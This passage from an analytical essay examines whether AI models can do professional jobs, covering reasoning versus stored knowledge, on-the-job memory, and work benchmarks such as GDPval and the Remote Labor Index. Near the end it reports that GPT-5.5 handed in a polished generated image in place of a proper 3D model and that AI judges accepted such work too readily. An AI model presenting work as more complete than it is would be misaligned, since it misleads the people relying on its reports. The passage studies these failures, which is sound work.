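| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not public | 91.7% | 91.9% |

VibeThinker matches much larger models in mathematics but falls well behind them in science, which requires more recall. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning compresses well because a few procedures, such as searching for a solution and correcting errors, apply to many problems. Facts are harder to compress because knowing one tells you little about the next, so a model needs more weights to store more of them.

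The scores in the row for Qwen3.5-4B suggest that a small model's abilities depend on its training data as well as its size. It is almost as small as VibeThinker, but scores six points higher in science and ten points lower in mathematics. VibeThinker began as an ordinary pre-trained model and then learned from the solutions of stronger models. It shows that a good reasoner can be small, but not that it could have learned to reason without first reading a huge amount.

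*HRM-Text* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of text a model needs for training. Its model does well on mathematics tests after training on 40 billion different tokens, compared with the 15 trillion that Patel cites for Llama 3. A person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would still need almost 700 years to read those 40 billion tokens. The paper proposes pairing a compact reasoning model with a separate store of facts, but its own model does not yet look anything up.

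Another approach keeps facts out of the weights from the beginning. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) marked the facts about people, places and other entities in the training text and copied them into a database. During training, the model learned to look up a fact whenever the text needed one. The fact itself didn't count towards the model's error, so training didn't push the model to memorise it. The model got more facts right than a standard model and did as well on tests of language understanding. A follow-up, *Co-LMLM* (2026), reports the same advantages with free text in place of a structured database. So a model can learn language without memorising every fact it reads. But these experiments remove only simple facts, not the concepts needed to understand them.

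People still disagree about how far reasoning can be separated from stored knowledge. Karpathy said in 2024, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. He therefore expected models to get larger before they could get smaller, because developers would need large models to rewrite the data. Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, worries that the entanglement goes deeper, because people learn to reason from concrete cases and a model without those cases might also lose the ability to reason.

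An experiment by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, is consistent with this worry. They used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, which brought a model with 8 billion weights to 91% on school mathematics problems. A method for doing mathematics can hardly fit in 26 bytes, so the model must have learned most of it in pre-training, alongside everything else it read.

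### Scoring knowledge and reasoning separately

In medicine, *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) tries to measure which of the two limits a model. GPT-4o splits the model's reasoning into steps and checks the fact behind each step against medical textbooks. The share of steps that pass is the Knowledge Index. The second score, information gain, measures how much a step helps. A separate model calculates its perplexity, a measure of how surprising it finds the correct answer, before and after each step. The average drop is

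(1/*t*) × [(PPL₀ − PPL₁) + (PPL₁ − PPL₂) + … + (PPL₍ₜ₋₁₎ − PPLₜ)]

where *t* is the number of steps and PPLᵢ is the perplexity after step *i*. The two scores can disagree, since a true statement may be useless and a false one may happen to point towards the right answer.

The researchers gave the same medical training to two models with 7 billion weights. One was an ordinary Qwen model, and the other had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics and coding problems. After the medical training, the ordinary model averaged 60.0% accuracy with a Knowledge Index of 64.2, while the other averaged 31.5% with an index of 54.3. Their information gain was nearly the same, at 2.35 and 2.31. The second model's reasoning steps were therefore about as useful on average, but the facts in them were wrong more often. On four of the five medical tests, accuracy followed the Knowledge Index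 more closely than it followed information gain.

That comparison is not decisive, because range restriction is a problem here too. Information gain varied only from 2.25 to 2.35 among the four trained models in the main results, so it could hardly have explained large differences in accuracy. The boundary between the two abilities is also partly a convention. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats them as the ends of a continuum, because most tasks require recalling information and then transforming it.

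Most importantly, the medical models had to answer from memory. The experiment is good evidence that skill in mathematics doesn't supply medical facts, but it can't show whether a good reasoner with a medical library would need to memorize them.

### Recalling, looking up and working out again

Models often store facts they can't produce on demand. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original context, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it. Two of the questions reversed the fact. For example, a model might correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first concert, but not which band played its first concert there.

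GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without thinking first. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that a model didn't know directly. The definitions widen the gap between stored and known facts, because a fact counts as "stored" after one success but as "known" only after four. Still, a model that fails a factual question may need better recall rather than more stored facts.

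Reasoning can itself cause errors. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning helps models recall facts, but that a model which invents a fact while reasoning is more likely to get the final answer wrong. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models without search and found that most gained little or no accuracy from reasoning for longer. When GPT-5 mini's reasoning increased from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, its share of false answers on one test rose by more than 15 percentage points. One open model's reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to fairly confident in that year, which was wrong.

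Zhao and colleagues also explain why there must be a limit. Call a fact arbitrary if nothing else implies it, such as a stranger's birthday. If *A* is the fact, *M* the trained model and *Y* whatever answer it computes, then

*I*(*A*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*)

where *I* is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Computation can rearrange what the model holds but can't add to it. If the model retained nothing about the birthday, its chance of naming the right day is about 1 in 365, whether it thinks for a second or a year. The same limit applies to the price of roof shingles in Tulsa.

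Whether remembering a fact takes less work than looking it up depends on how often the job uses it. If a person needs half an hour to learn a rule and three minutes to look it up, learning it saves time after ten uses, provided the rule hasn't changed by then. A model performs roughly 2 × weights × tokens arithmetic operations to read or produce text. A model with a billion weights that reads 30,000 tokens of policy therefore does about as much work as a model with a trillion weights that answers from memory in 30 tokens. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which further reduces the work of answering from memory.

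But a large model also uses compute on facts it doesn't need for the task. Goedecke points out that a model sorting someone's email still has to multiply through weights that store television plots and the kings of England. For rare facts, he thinks a short summary from a search takes several orders of magnitude less compute. This favours storing the facts a job uses constantly in the model and looking up the rest. Facts that change every month belong in a database anyway.

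Reasoning can also produce knowledge that makes later reasoning faster. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, combined a neural network that suggested good moves with a search that worked out what would follow from them. It played against itself, and its developers used the results to improve the network, so later searches started from better suggestions. Its successor, AlphaZero, needed only the rules to start this loop. Similarly, a model that takes an hour to work out how two exclusions interact could save its conclusion and settle the next such claim in seconds.

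Even an excellent reasoner would probably accumulate a lot of knowledge, because working everything out afresh would be wasteful. But it needs reliable feedback to catch mistakes in what it stores. Go provides that feedback because every game has a winner. In insurance, a mistaken note about exclusions could spoil hundreds of claims before anyone noticed.

### Is looking things up only a workaround?

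Hendrycks and colleagues call reliance on search a "capability contortion". They argue that search makes up for unreliable recall and also hides the lack of a lasting memory that a model updates from its own experience. They make a similar complaint about long context windows, which people fill with whole projects because the model would otherwise forget them. This takes a lot of computing and, they argue, stops working on tasks that last days or weeks.

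An employer can reasonably argue that it doesn't matter whether a model remembers facts or looks them up in documents, as long as the results are good. Human examiners keep policies in filing cabinets, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it. The argument is weaker for knowledge gained through experience, because a model's lack of memory then affects the results. A model can look up a supervisor's correction from last week only if someone, or the model itself, saved it in a form that a later search will find.

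### What has to stay in memory

Nobody has yet removed most of a model's facts and then given it a whole job, so any estimate of the minimum knowledge it must store is partly a guess. The steps of a look-up suggest that a model handling insurance claims would need language and the concepts behind the words. It would also need a rough understanding of insurance, building and medicine, including the terms experts use and which documents overrule others, and enough general knowledge to recognize an absurd search result.

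Karpathy concedes much of this. He says a model that looked everything up couldn't think in its head, so it has to keep "some basic curriculum", without the esoteric facts. That curriculum is broad but shallow, probably like a good introductory course in each subject. The model can look up clause numbers, prices and court citations. In principle it could also look up facts that the job uses fifty times a day, but storing them is likely to be more efficient.

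The leading models already store far more than this. But their high hallucination rates suggest that many of them would still make poor cognitive cores, because they often guess at a missing fact instead of recognising that they need to look it up.

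## Knowledge that is not written down

A model can look up an answer only if somebody has recorded it where the model can find it. New claims examiners spend their first months asking colleagues questions, and many of the answers aren't in any document. If a job depends on answers like these, a model could know everything on the public internet and still lack knowledge it needs to do the job well.

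### Three kinds of missing knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge people use but have not put, or cannot put, into words. Ide and Talamàs describe it with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's phrase that people "know more than they can tell". In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek drew attention to knowledge of particular circumstances, which is knowledge of facts about a time and place that only the people there have. Firm-specific knowledge is useful in one company and nearly worthless elsewhere. The concept comes from the economist Gary Becker's work on why employers pay for some kinds of training and not others.

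| Kind | What a claims examiner might know | Why public training text lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit skill | That a caller sounds confused, not evasive | Nobody can state the rule |
| Particular circumstances | That last week's hail missed the south side of town | It is too new and too local |
| Firm-specific knowledge | That a file marked "hold" needs a manager's signature | It is private |

More general knowledge wouldn't help with any of the three kinds, but only tacit skill is hard to put into words. Somebody could write down where the hail fell and what "hold" means, so the difficulty is getting those facts to the model and keeping them current. The kinds can also overlap. For example, knowing how a particular manager likes bad news phrased is both tacit and firm-specific.

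### The argument from learning on the job

The best-known version of the argument comes from Dwarkesh Patel, in a Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) post on AI timelines. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to clean up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten, but the bigger problem was that they didn't get better with practice. A model's suggestions improved within a session after he rewrote a few paragraphs for it, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. His human editors had become very good by noticing many small things over time.

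Patel concludes that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements. A model that can't do this may do most of a job's subtasks passably and still be unable to replace the employee. He compares giving it better instructions after each failure to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He guessed that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that white-collar tasks would be automated within five years even if progress stopped, because it is fairly easy to collect data on them.

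In a reply to the post, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that learning on the job matters but thought models usually failed for other reasons, such as being confused or bad at acting on their own. This was a good point in 2025, but it is weaker now that models handle much longer tasks. If they keep improving at everything else, the inability to learn on the job will account for more of the failures that remain.

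Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. A co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* replied with an estimate of the end of 2028, arguing that automated AI research would speed up the solution. In a later Dwarkesh Podcast post, Patel expected partial versions of this ability soon and human-level learning perhaps five to ten years after that.

### Keeping the whole history

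The simplest remedy is to keep all the earlier work in the context window, so that the model has the exact text of the supervisor's correction and the letter that prompted it. The first limit is space. If a claim file takes 30,000 tokens, a million-token window holds 33 files, and an examiner who handles seven a day would fill it in a week.

Models also don't always learn from what they read. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 texts containing material that models were very unlikely to have met, such as the legal system of an invented country. Without the text, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. With it, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, and the average was 17.2%. The texts averaged only 10,400 tokens, so length can't explain most of the failures. The models often ignored what the text said. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*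 (2026) reports that twelve methods meant to help gave limited gains over supplying the full text.

The models' average score fell to 11.8% on tasks where they had to find a pattern in data or simulate a complicated environment. This suggests they may struggle to learn tacit knowledge, which newcomers have to pick up from cases because nobody can state the rule. Newer models presumably do better, but it would be useful to know whether they have closed this gap or only raised both scores.

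A longer history can even make agents perform worse. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on up to 40 programming tasks, or up to 20 personal-assistant tasks, in a single session and compared the results with those from fresh sessions. With a context window of 200,000 tokens, and older material summarized when it filled up, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on average within two percentage points of their success rates in fresh sessions, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. With a window of a million tokens, programming success rates fell by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus and 15.1 for DeepSeek, compared with fresh sessions.

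The agents did produce 20% to 60% fewer tokens, partly because they reused scripts and no longer had to explore the code. But a programmer who had fixed 39 bugs in a program would probably be better at fixing the fortieth, whereas these agents were mostly just quicker. They also became less consistent. GPT-5.4's average success rate at programming hardly changed, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 percentage points.

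### Notes and memory files

A model can also write notes. After each insurance claim it records a lesson, such as "if the roof is over fifteen years old, ask for the last inspection report", and before later claims it searches for lessons that apply. Notes take up much less room than the full history, but they preserve only what the model could put into words.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested their own company's memory system on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, running each task four times. All the agents could search about 700 policy documents, so the system's notes had to add something beyond ordinary look-up. Mistral Large's success rate rose to 1.6 times its rate without notes when the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it also received the correct actions after each failure. With these corrections, Claude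 Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

These are large gains, but they are easier to achieve on this test because it repeats the same tasks, while an examiner rarely gets the same claim twice. Without notes, Mistral never solved 84 of the tasks. With corrections, it solved 22 of those at least once but failed the other 62 all four times, even though it had received the answer after the first failure. Memory is probably only part of the reason, since the best models reach only about 40% on this test even when given the right documents.

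Notes do have one advantage over a person's memory. Mistral and Sonnet each did better when they read notes the other had written, so an office could pass a model's experience on to its replacement, which it can't do when an examiner retires.

Notes go wrong in several ways:

- They leave out the reason for a decision. Patel describes Claude Code undoing an improvement because the summary of the session didn't explain why he and the model had made it.
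- They turn up in the wrong place. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a repair rule from one kind of programming problem that enters the prompts for other kinds through a shared memory.
- They preserve mistakes. One of Froger and colleagues' agents wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, and it reused the script in later tasks. Runs with fixed limits like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything.

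Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared notes with plain history. Their test has six sequences of related problems, each with a hidden structure that a system can discover only by working on them. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure labels, and halfway through the labels change. Each system works through the problems once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh every time. Its gain is

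(score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. These are the average gains for three of the models:

| Model | Plain history | Notepad kept by the model | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | Claude Code 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | Mem0 20.2%, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% |
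| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | Not tested |

No dedicated memory system that Asawa and colleagues tested clearly beat plain history, which itself captured at most a quarter of the possible gain. They conclude that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems, but that holds only for the notepad with Sonnet and GPT-5.4. Gemini did slightly better with the notepad, and Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories automatically, did as well as plain history. Agents often stuck to early mistakes even when feedback contradicted them. On a set of epidemiology problems, hardly any system learned anything, although experts had judged the structure learnable.

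### Training on the firm's records

An insurer could also change the model's weights by training it on ten years of closed claims to decide claims and write letters as its best examiners did. To lower the cost, it could leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, called a LoRA adapter. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an adapter that keeps adjusting to new experience as one possible form of long-term memory. Unlike notes, training can store a pattern that neither the examiners nor the model could describe.

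Tablan and colleagues list three drawbacks of further training: the equipment it requires, the risk that it overwrites old abilities ("catastrophic forgetting"), and the new round of safety checks needed after every update. The records are also flawed, because a closed file shows what the examiner decided but often not why, and the decision may be wrong. Files from before a change in the policy wording train the model on the old rule.

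Greenblatt thinks people learn on the job much as models do, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thinks models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he considers these differences of degree. The *AI 2027* co-author imagines developers training models further on recent work every week, and eventually every day.

Pooling records can make up for a model learning less than a person from each example, but only if enough examples exist. Suppose a claims examiner handles 1,000 claims a year and needs a year's worth to learn to recognise an inflated repair bill, while a model needs 50,000 claims. A company with a hundred examiners handles that many in six months, and every copy of the model then has the skill. But there may be only one report of where last week's hail fell, and a particular manager may have complained about a letter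 only two or three times.

Updating the weights seems the best remedy for tacit skill, but it has the least evidence here, because neither Asawa and colleagues nor Tablan and colleagues tested it. There is better evidence that training can help a model use its experience. Froger and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion weights on assistant tasks that followed a long earlier session, then tested it on programming, which it hadn't practised. It lost 6.0 points when it worked through the programming tasks in one session, compared with 21.9 for a version trained on the same kind of assistant tasks one at a time. This training doesn't put an office's knowledge into the weights, but the result weakens Patel's claim that there is no obvious way to start.

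### Learning rules that nobody has stated

Ide and Talamàs think AI differs from earlier software because it can use knowledge nobody has codified. Ordinary claims software can apply a deductible because a programmer wrote the rule, but nobody could write a rule for hearing that a caller is confused. A model that learns from examples doesn't need one. Ide and Talamàs describe the knowledge in its weights as "codifiable to machines but not humans". Once one model has this knowledge, a firm can run as many copies as it can pay for, whereas an experienced examiner can take only one call at a time.

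They assume this without testing it, but language offers good evidence for it. English speakers say "a big red truck" and not "a red big truck", though most couldn't state the rule. Models learned to follow it from text, so they can learn at least some tacit knowledge.

Much office know-how leaves very few written traces, unlike word order, which is evident in billions of sentences. Wong (2026) argues in *The Skill Content of AI* that some of this know-how leaves none. For example, a teacher can sense that a student has shut down from something that no training text contains. Wong thinks this limit is permanent. In Wong's economic model, AI has no data on such experience, and for some tasks no amount of other skill can make up for the missing data. AI's output on those tasks is therefore zero, however cheap computing becomes.

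The permanence follows from the assumption, so the model isn't evidence that the permanence is real. Recordings of calls, paired with the outcomes of the claims, would contain at least part of what an examiner responds to. Wong also cites an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely than those without it to solve a problem that combined an executive's interview with company data. But an AI model can read both, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Poor reasoning, or too much trust in GPT-4, looks like a more likely cause than missing experience.

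Ide and Talamàs are probably right about the kind of knowledge AI can acquire, but how much of an office's tacit knowledge it can acquire depends on what the office records.

### How far systems have moved from zero

Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a model can store long-term memories by having a tester teach it something, such as a named cipher or a rule to always use the Oxford comma. After two days' to a week's worth of other experiences, the tester opens a new session, switches off external tools, and checks whether the model still knows it. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories. A model with fixed weights and nowhere to keep notes has to score zero, however intelligent it is, because nothing from the old session reaches the new one.

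A newer system with a notes file would probably pass the easier parts, such as the Oxford comma rule, which fits on one line. But Hendrycks and colleagues haven't scored such a system, and their rules don't make clear whether a notes file counts as an external tool. Asawa and colleagues measured a gain equal to a quarter of what was possible. This suggests that complete systems are no longer at zero in practice, but it can't be converted into a score of two and a half points out of ten.

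Adam Khoja, who worked on the AGI definition, expects ordinary research and engineering to solve the problem. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) mainly argues that most of the remaining gaps can be closed this way. Khoja gives even odds to an AGI score of at least 95 by the end of 2028, and the article's publisher quotes him as more confident since newer models came out. To reach 95, a system would need at least five of the ten points for storing memories.

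The test closest to office work is *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which experts wrote based on 89 professional roles. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments that build on each other, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all assignments when it could revise each one once after feedback, and it finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

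That steep drop might look like a failure to learn, but an agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing every assignment would produce almost the same numbers:

| Share of tasks still passing | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 86% | 57% | 39% | 33% | 23% |
| Fixed 75% chance each time | 75% | 56% | 42% | 32% | 24% |

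The match doesn't show that the agent learned nothing, either. Later assignments have longer checklists, so the pass rate might have held steady because growing experience offset growing difficulty. Or the tasks that remained in the later stages may have been easier. The researchers say that isolating the effect of retained knowledge would require a comparison with an agent whose memory is wiped before each task, which they haven't run.

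The grading is also strict, because an assignment passes only if it meets every item on a list of about 27. The AI grader agreed with people on 96.9% of items. If its disagreements were independent from item to item, it would agree with people on every item in a list only about 42% of the time, so some of the failures may be the grader's mistakes.

An agent's performance seems to depend heavily on how a developer organises the memory and tools around the model. With the same six models, the agent program Hermes-Agent averaged 28.2%, while OpenClaw averaged 16.8%. A firm could therefore get a much better agent without waiting for a better model, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from memory.

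### Does this count as crystallised knowledge?

Unwritten knowledge counts as crystallised knowledge, because the definition doesn't require people to be able to explain what they know. Being able to tell when a caller is confused is a habit of judgement of the kind Cattell described, and knowing where the hail fell and what "hold" means fits just as well. The ability to *acquire* such knowledge is separate. A note in a file should count too, provided the system reliably finds it when it matters.

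The threshold for automating a job then depends less on what a model knows at release than on what it can learn while doing the job. A model can have more than enough general knowledge for the job and still fall short, because some of the facts it needs didn't exist when its training ended. A fast learner, like the brilliant newcomer to insurance, could start without this knowledge but would still have to acquire it.

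The threshold varies by workplace. It is low in an office where the guidelines cover nearly every case and the files are similar. An employer can also lower it by recording more, such as every correction a supervisor makes and the reason for it. A direct test would be to give a system and a new examiner the same files and corrections for six months, then count how often each still had to ask for help.

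## How AI performs on whole pieces of professional work

Researchers have given AI models single assignments that professionals are normally paid to do, such as writing a report from a folder of documents, and compared the results with a professional's. A six-month trial in a real office would be slower and more expensive.

These tests give more direct evidence about automation than tests of single abilities. With only separate scores for knowledge, reading and planning, you have to guess whether a model's strength in one makes up for its weakness in another. A model that completes a whole assignment well must have enough of every ability the assignment needed. A failure is less informative, because a bad report can look much the same whether the model misread the request, didn't know the subject or never checked its work.

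Completing an assignment is much less than doing a job. A claims examiner decides which of forty open files to deal with first, calms an angry claimant on the phone, and has to answer for a refusal that a court overturns eight months later. In the tests, someone else has chosen the task, there is nobody to talk to, and the model's responsibility ends when it hands in the work. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that progress on such tests should go along with real usefulness, but that even high scores wouldn't imply end-to-end automation of a profession because the tasks are so self-contained.

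### GDPval

OpenAI's test GDPval, named after gross domestic product, covers 44 occupations, including compliance officers, social workers and film editors (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025). They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital.

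OpenAI then hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and a finished product made by a professional. At least three reviewers checked every task. OpenAI published 220 of them, and the median one takes an expert five hours. The requests are precise. For example, one on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* is for a stage plot, and it specifies which microphones the model can leave out.

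Graders from the same occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked the work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, since OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, so the result of any single comparison depends a fair amount on the grader.

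A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the grader found its work as good as the professional's or better. The 2025 scores below come from Patwardhan and colleagues and from Gizmodo, and the 2026 scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026):

| Model | Results published | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 12.4% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 47.6% |
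| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

In the first round, according to Gizmodo, models did particularly well on the work of software developers, but also on that of sales managers, rental clerks and shipping clerks.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 doesn't make clear whether people or a model graded the newer results. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reported scores on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the current version compares models with one another and fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866. By the usual formula for such ratings, judges should prefer Opus's work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. These scores don't compare either model with an employee, so the figures from April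 are more useful here, although they cover older models.

### What a win rate leaves out

AI work can be usable even when it loses to an experienced professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost. These experts rated about 29% of it as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Most of the rest was acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% of cases the second expert preferred the model's version.

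GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of its comparisons and lost the other 61% or so. If all the work that won or tied was usable, only about 18% of its work overall was unusable, and about 1.8% was catastrophic. Having only 18% of its work unusable makes GPT-5 look much more capable than its 38.8% score does. But the 1.8% rate would rule it out for unsupervised claims work, because an examiner who handles 1,000 claims a year would make about 18 catastrophic mistakes at that rate. Newer models presumably make fewer such mistakes, but their higher win rates don't prove it.

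The need to catch these mistakes also limits how much time a model can save. Suppose an expert lets a model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time for the review, *H* the time the expert would need alone, and *w* the chance that the model's work passes. On average, experts needed 404 minutes for a task and 109 minutes to review one, while GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes. With *w* at 39%, the total is 360 minutes, so the expert works only 1.12 times as fast as before. With GPT-5.5's 84.9% and the same times, the expert would be 2.3 times as fast. Even if the model's work always passed, the speed-up would be only 3.6 times as long as somebody reviewed everything.

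Without the review, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert. Most of the possible savings therefore depend on being able to trust its work without checking it, which a test of average quality doesn't measure.

GDPval also leaves out much of what a new employee spends the first months learning. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people, and they put the full context into each request. When they cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing hints such as where to find the data and how to lay out the result, GPT-5 did worse, struggling to work out the context. An experienced employee would often know these things without being told, so this experiment is closer to ordinary office work than the main test is.

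### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a training data supplier, built the test described in *Remote Labor Index* from freelance work. They recruited 358 freelancers through the website Upwork, bought samples of their past work, and added some projects from elsewhere. After removing unsuitable projects, they had 240 in 23 categories. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took hundreds of hours.

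An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Three evaluators then decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met it on six projects, or 2.5%.

The researchers report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because two people who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time. More usefully, the researchers checked every acceptance themselves, and found no wrongly rejected work when they rechecked 50 randomly chosen comparisons. But a sample that small could miss wrongly rejected work even if it made up 5.8% of the total, so the true acceptance rate in 2025 may have been a few points higher.

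For several months the rate hardly moved. In June 2026, Dunham (2026), in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, quoted Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a researcher at Scale AI, who noted that agents were still below 5%. By the middle of July that was out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these rates:

| System | Automation rate |
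|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* had given Fable 5 a rate of 16.1%. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. A rate of 16.1% corresponds to 35 of 218 projects, and 15.8% to 38 of 240. The rate most likely fell because the Center finished the evaluation and Fable 5 passed three of the last 22 projects.

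The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% also reflects a better setup for the agents. In 2025 the average attempt cost $2.34, and agents with access to a graphical desktop had an hour by default. In 2026 the agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, since an employer would supply good tools too, but better models alone don't account for the sixfold rise.

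Fable 5 is no longer among the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This kind of design is a large part of the Remote Labor Index, so the best systems at the end of 2026 would probably score well above 15.8% on it.

### How AI graders overrated the newer models

Evaluating a building plan or an animation takes an expert's time, so the Center tried to automate that too. It built an AI judge that opened the model's work and the professional's and decided whether a client would accept the model's. The Center adjusted the judge's strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier systems, as people had. It then applied the same judge to two newer models:

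| Model | People accepted | AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer decide which of two versions is better, but it was nearly useless for deciding whether either was good enough. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such a judge can go wrong. The task was to redesign a bathroom and produce pictures of it from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. To notice this, the judge would have had to open the 3D model in design software and inspect it, which is the kind of work that agents are still bad at.

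AI judges may do less badly on GDPval, because models can inspect text more easily than 3D files. Patwardhan and colleagues' automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts. But an agreement rate from 2025 can't rule out a bias that appears only with newer models, whose mistakes look more polished. Similarly, if an insurer used one model to approve another's letters, the acceptance rate could rise because the letters had improved or because their faults had become harder for the judge to spot.

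### Partial credit on Agents' Last Exam

Another test from 2026, Agents' Last Exam, covers long professional workflows in 55 fields. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 55.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 53.6%. These scores almost certainly include partial credit, so Astra probably completes fewer than three out of five workflows.

The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* lists each system's mean score and pass rate in June. Claude Code with Fable 5 had a mean score of 40.5% but passed only 22.0% of the tasks. OpenAI also gave Fable 5 a score of 40.5% when comparing it with its own models in July, so OpenAI seems to be using mean scores. Most systems in the June results passed none of the tasks in the hardest group.

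The two measures can rank systems differently. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of tasks with a mean score of 42.8%, while another agent program with the same model passed 23.0% with a mean of 45.8%. An employer who wants help with drafts might prefer the second, but the pass rate is the more relevant measure for full automation.

### Why the models fail

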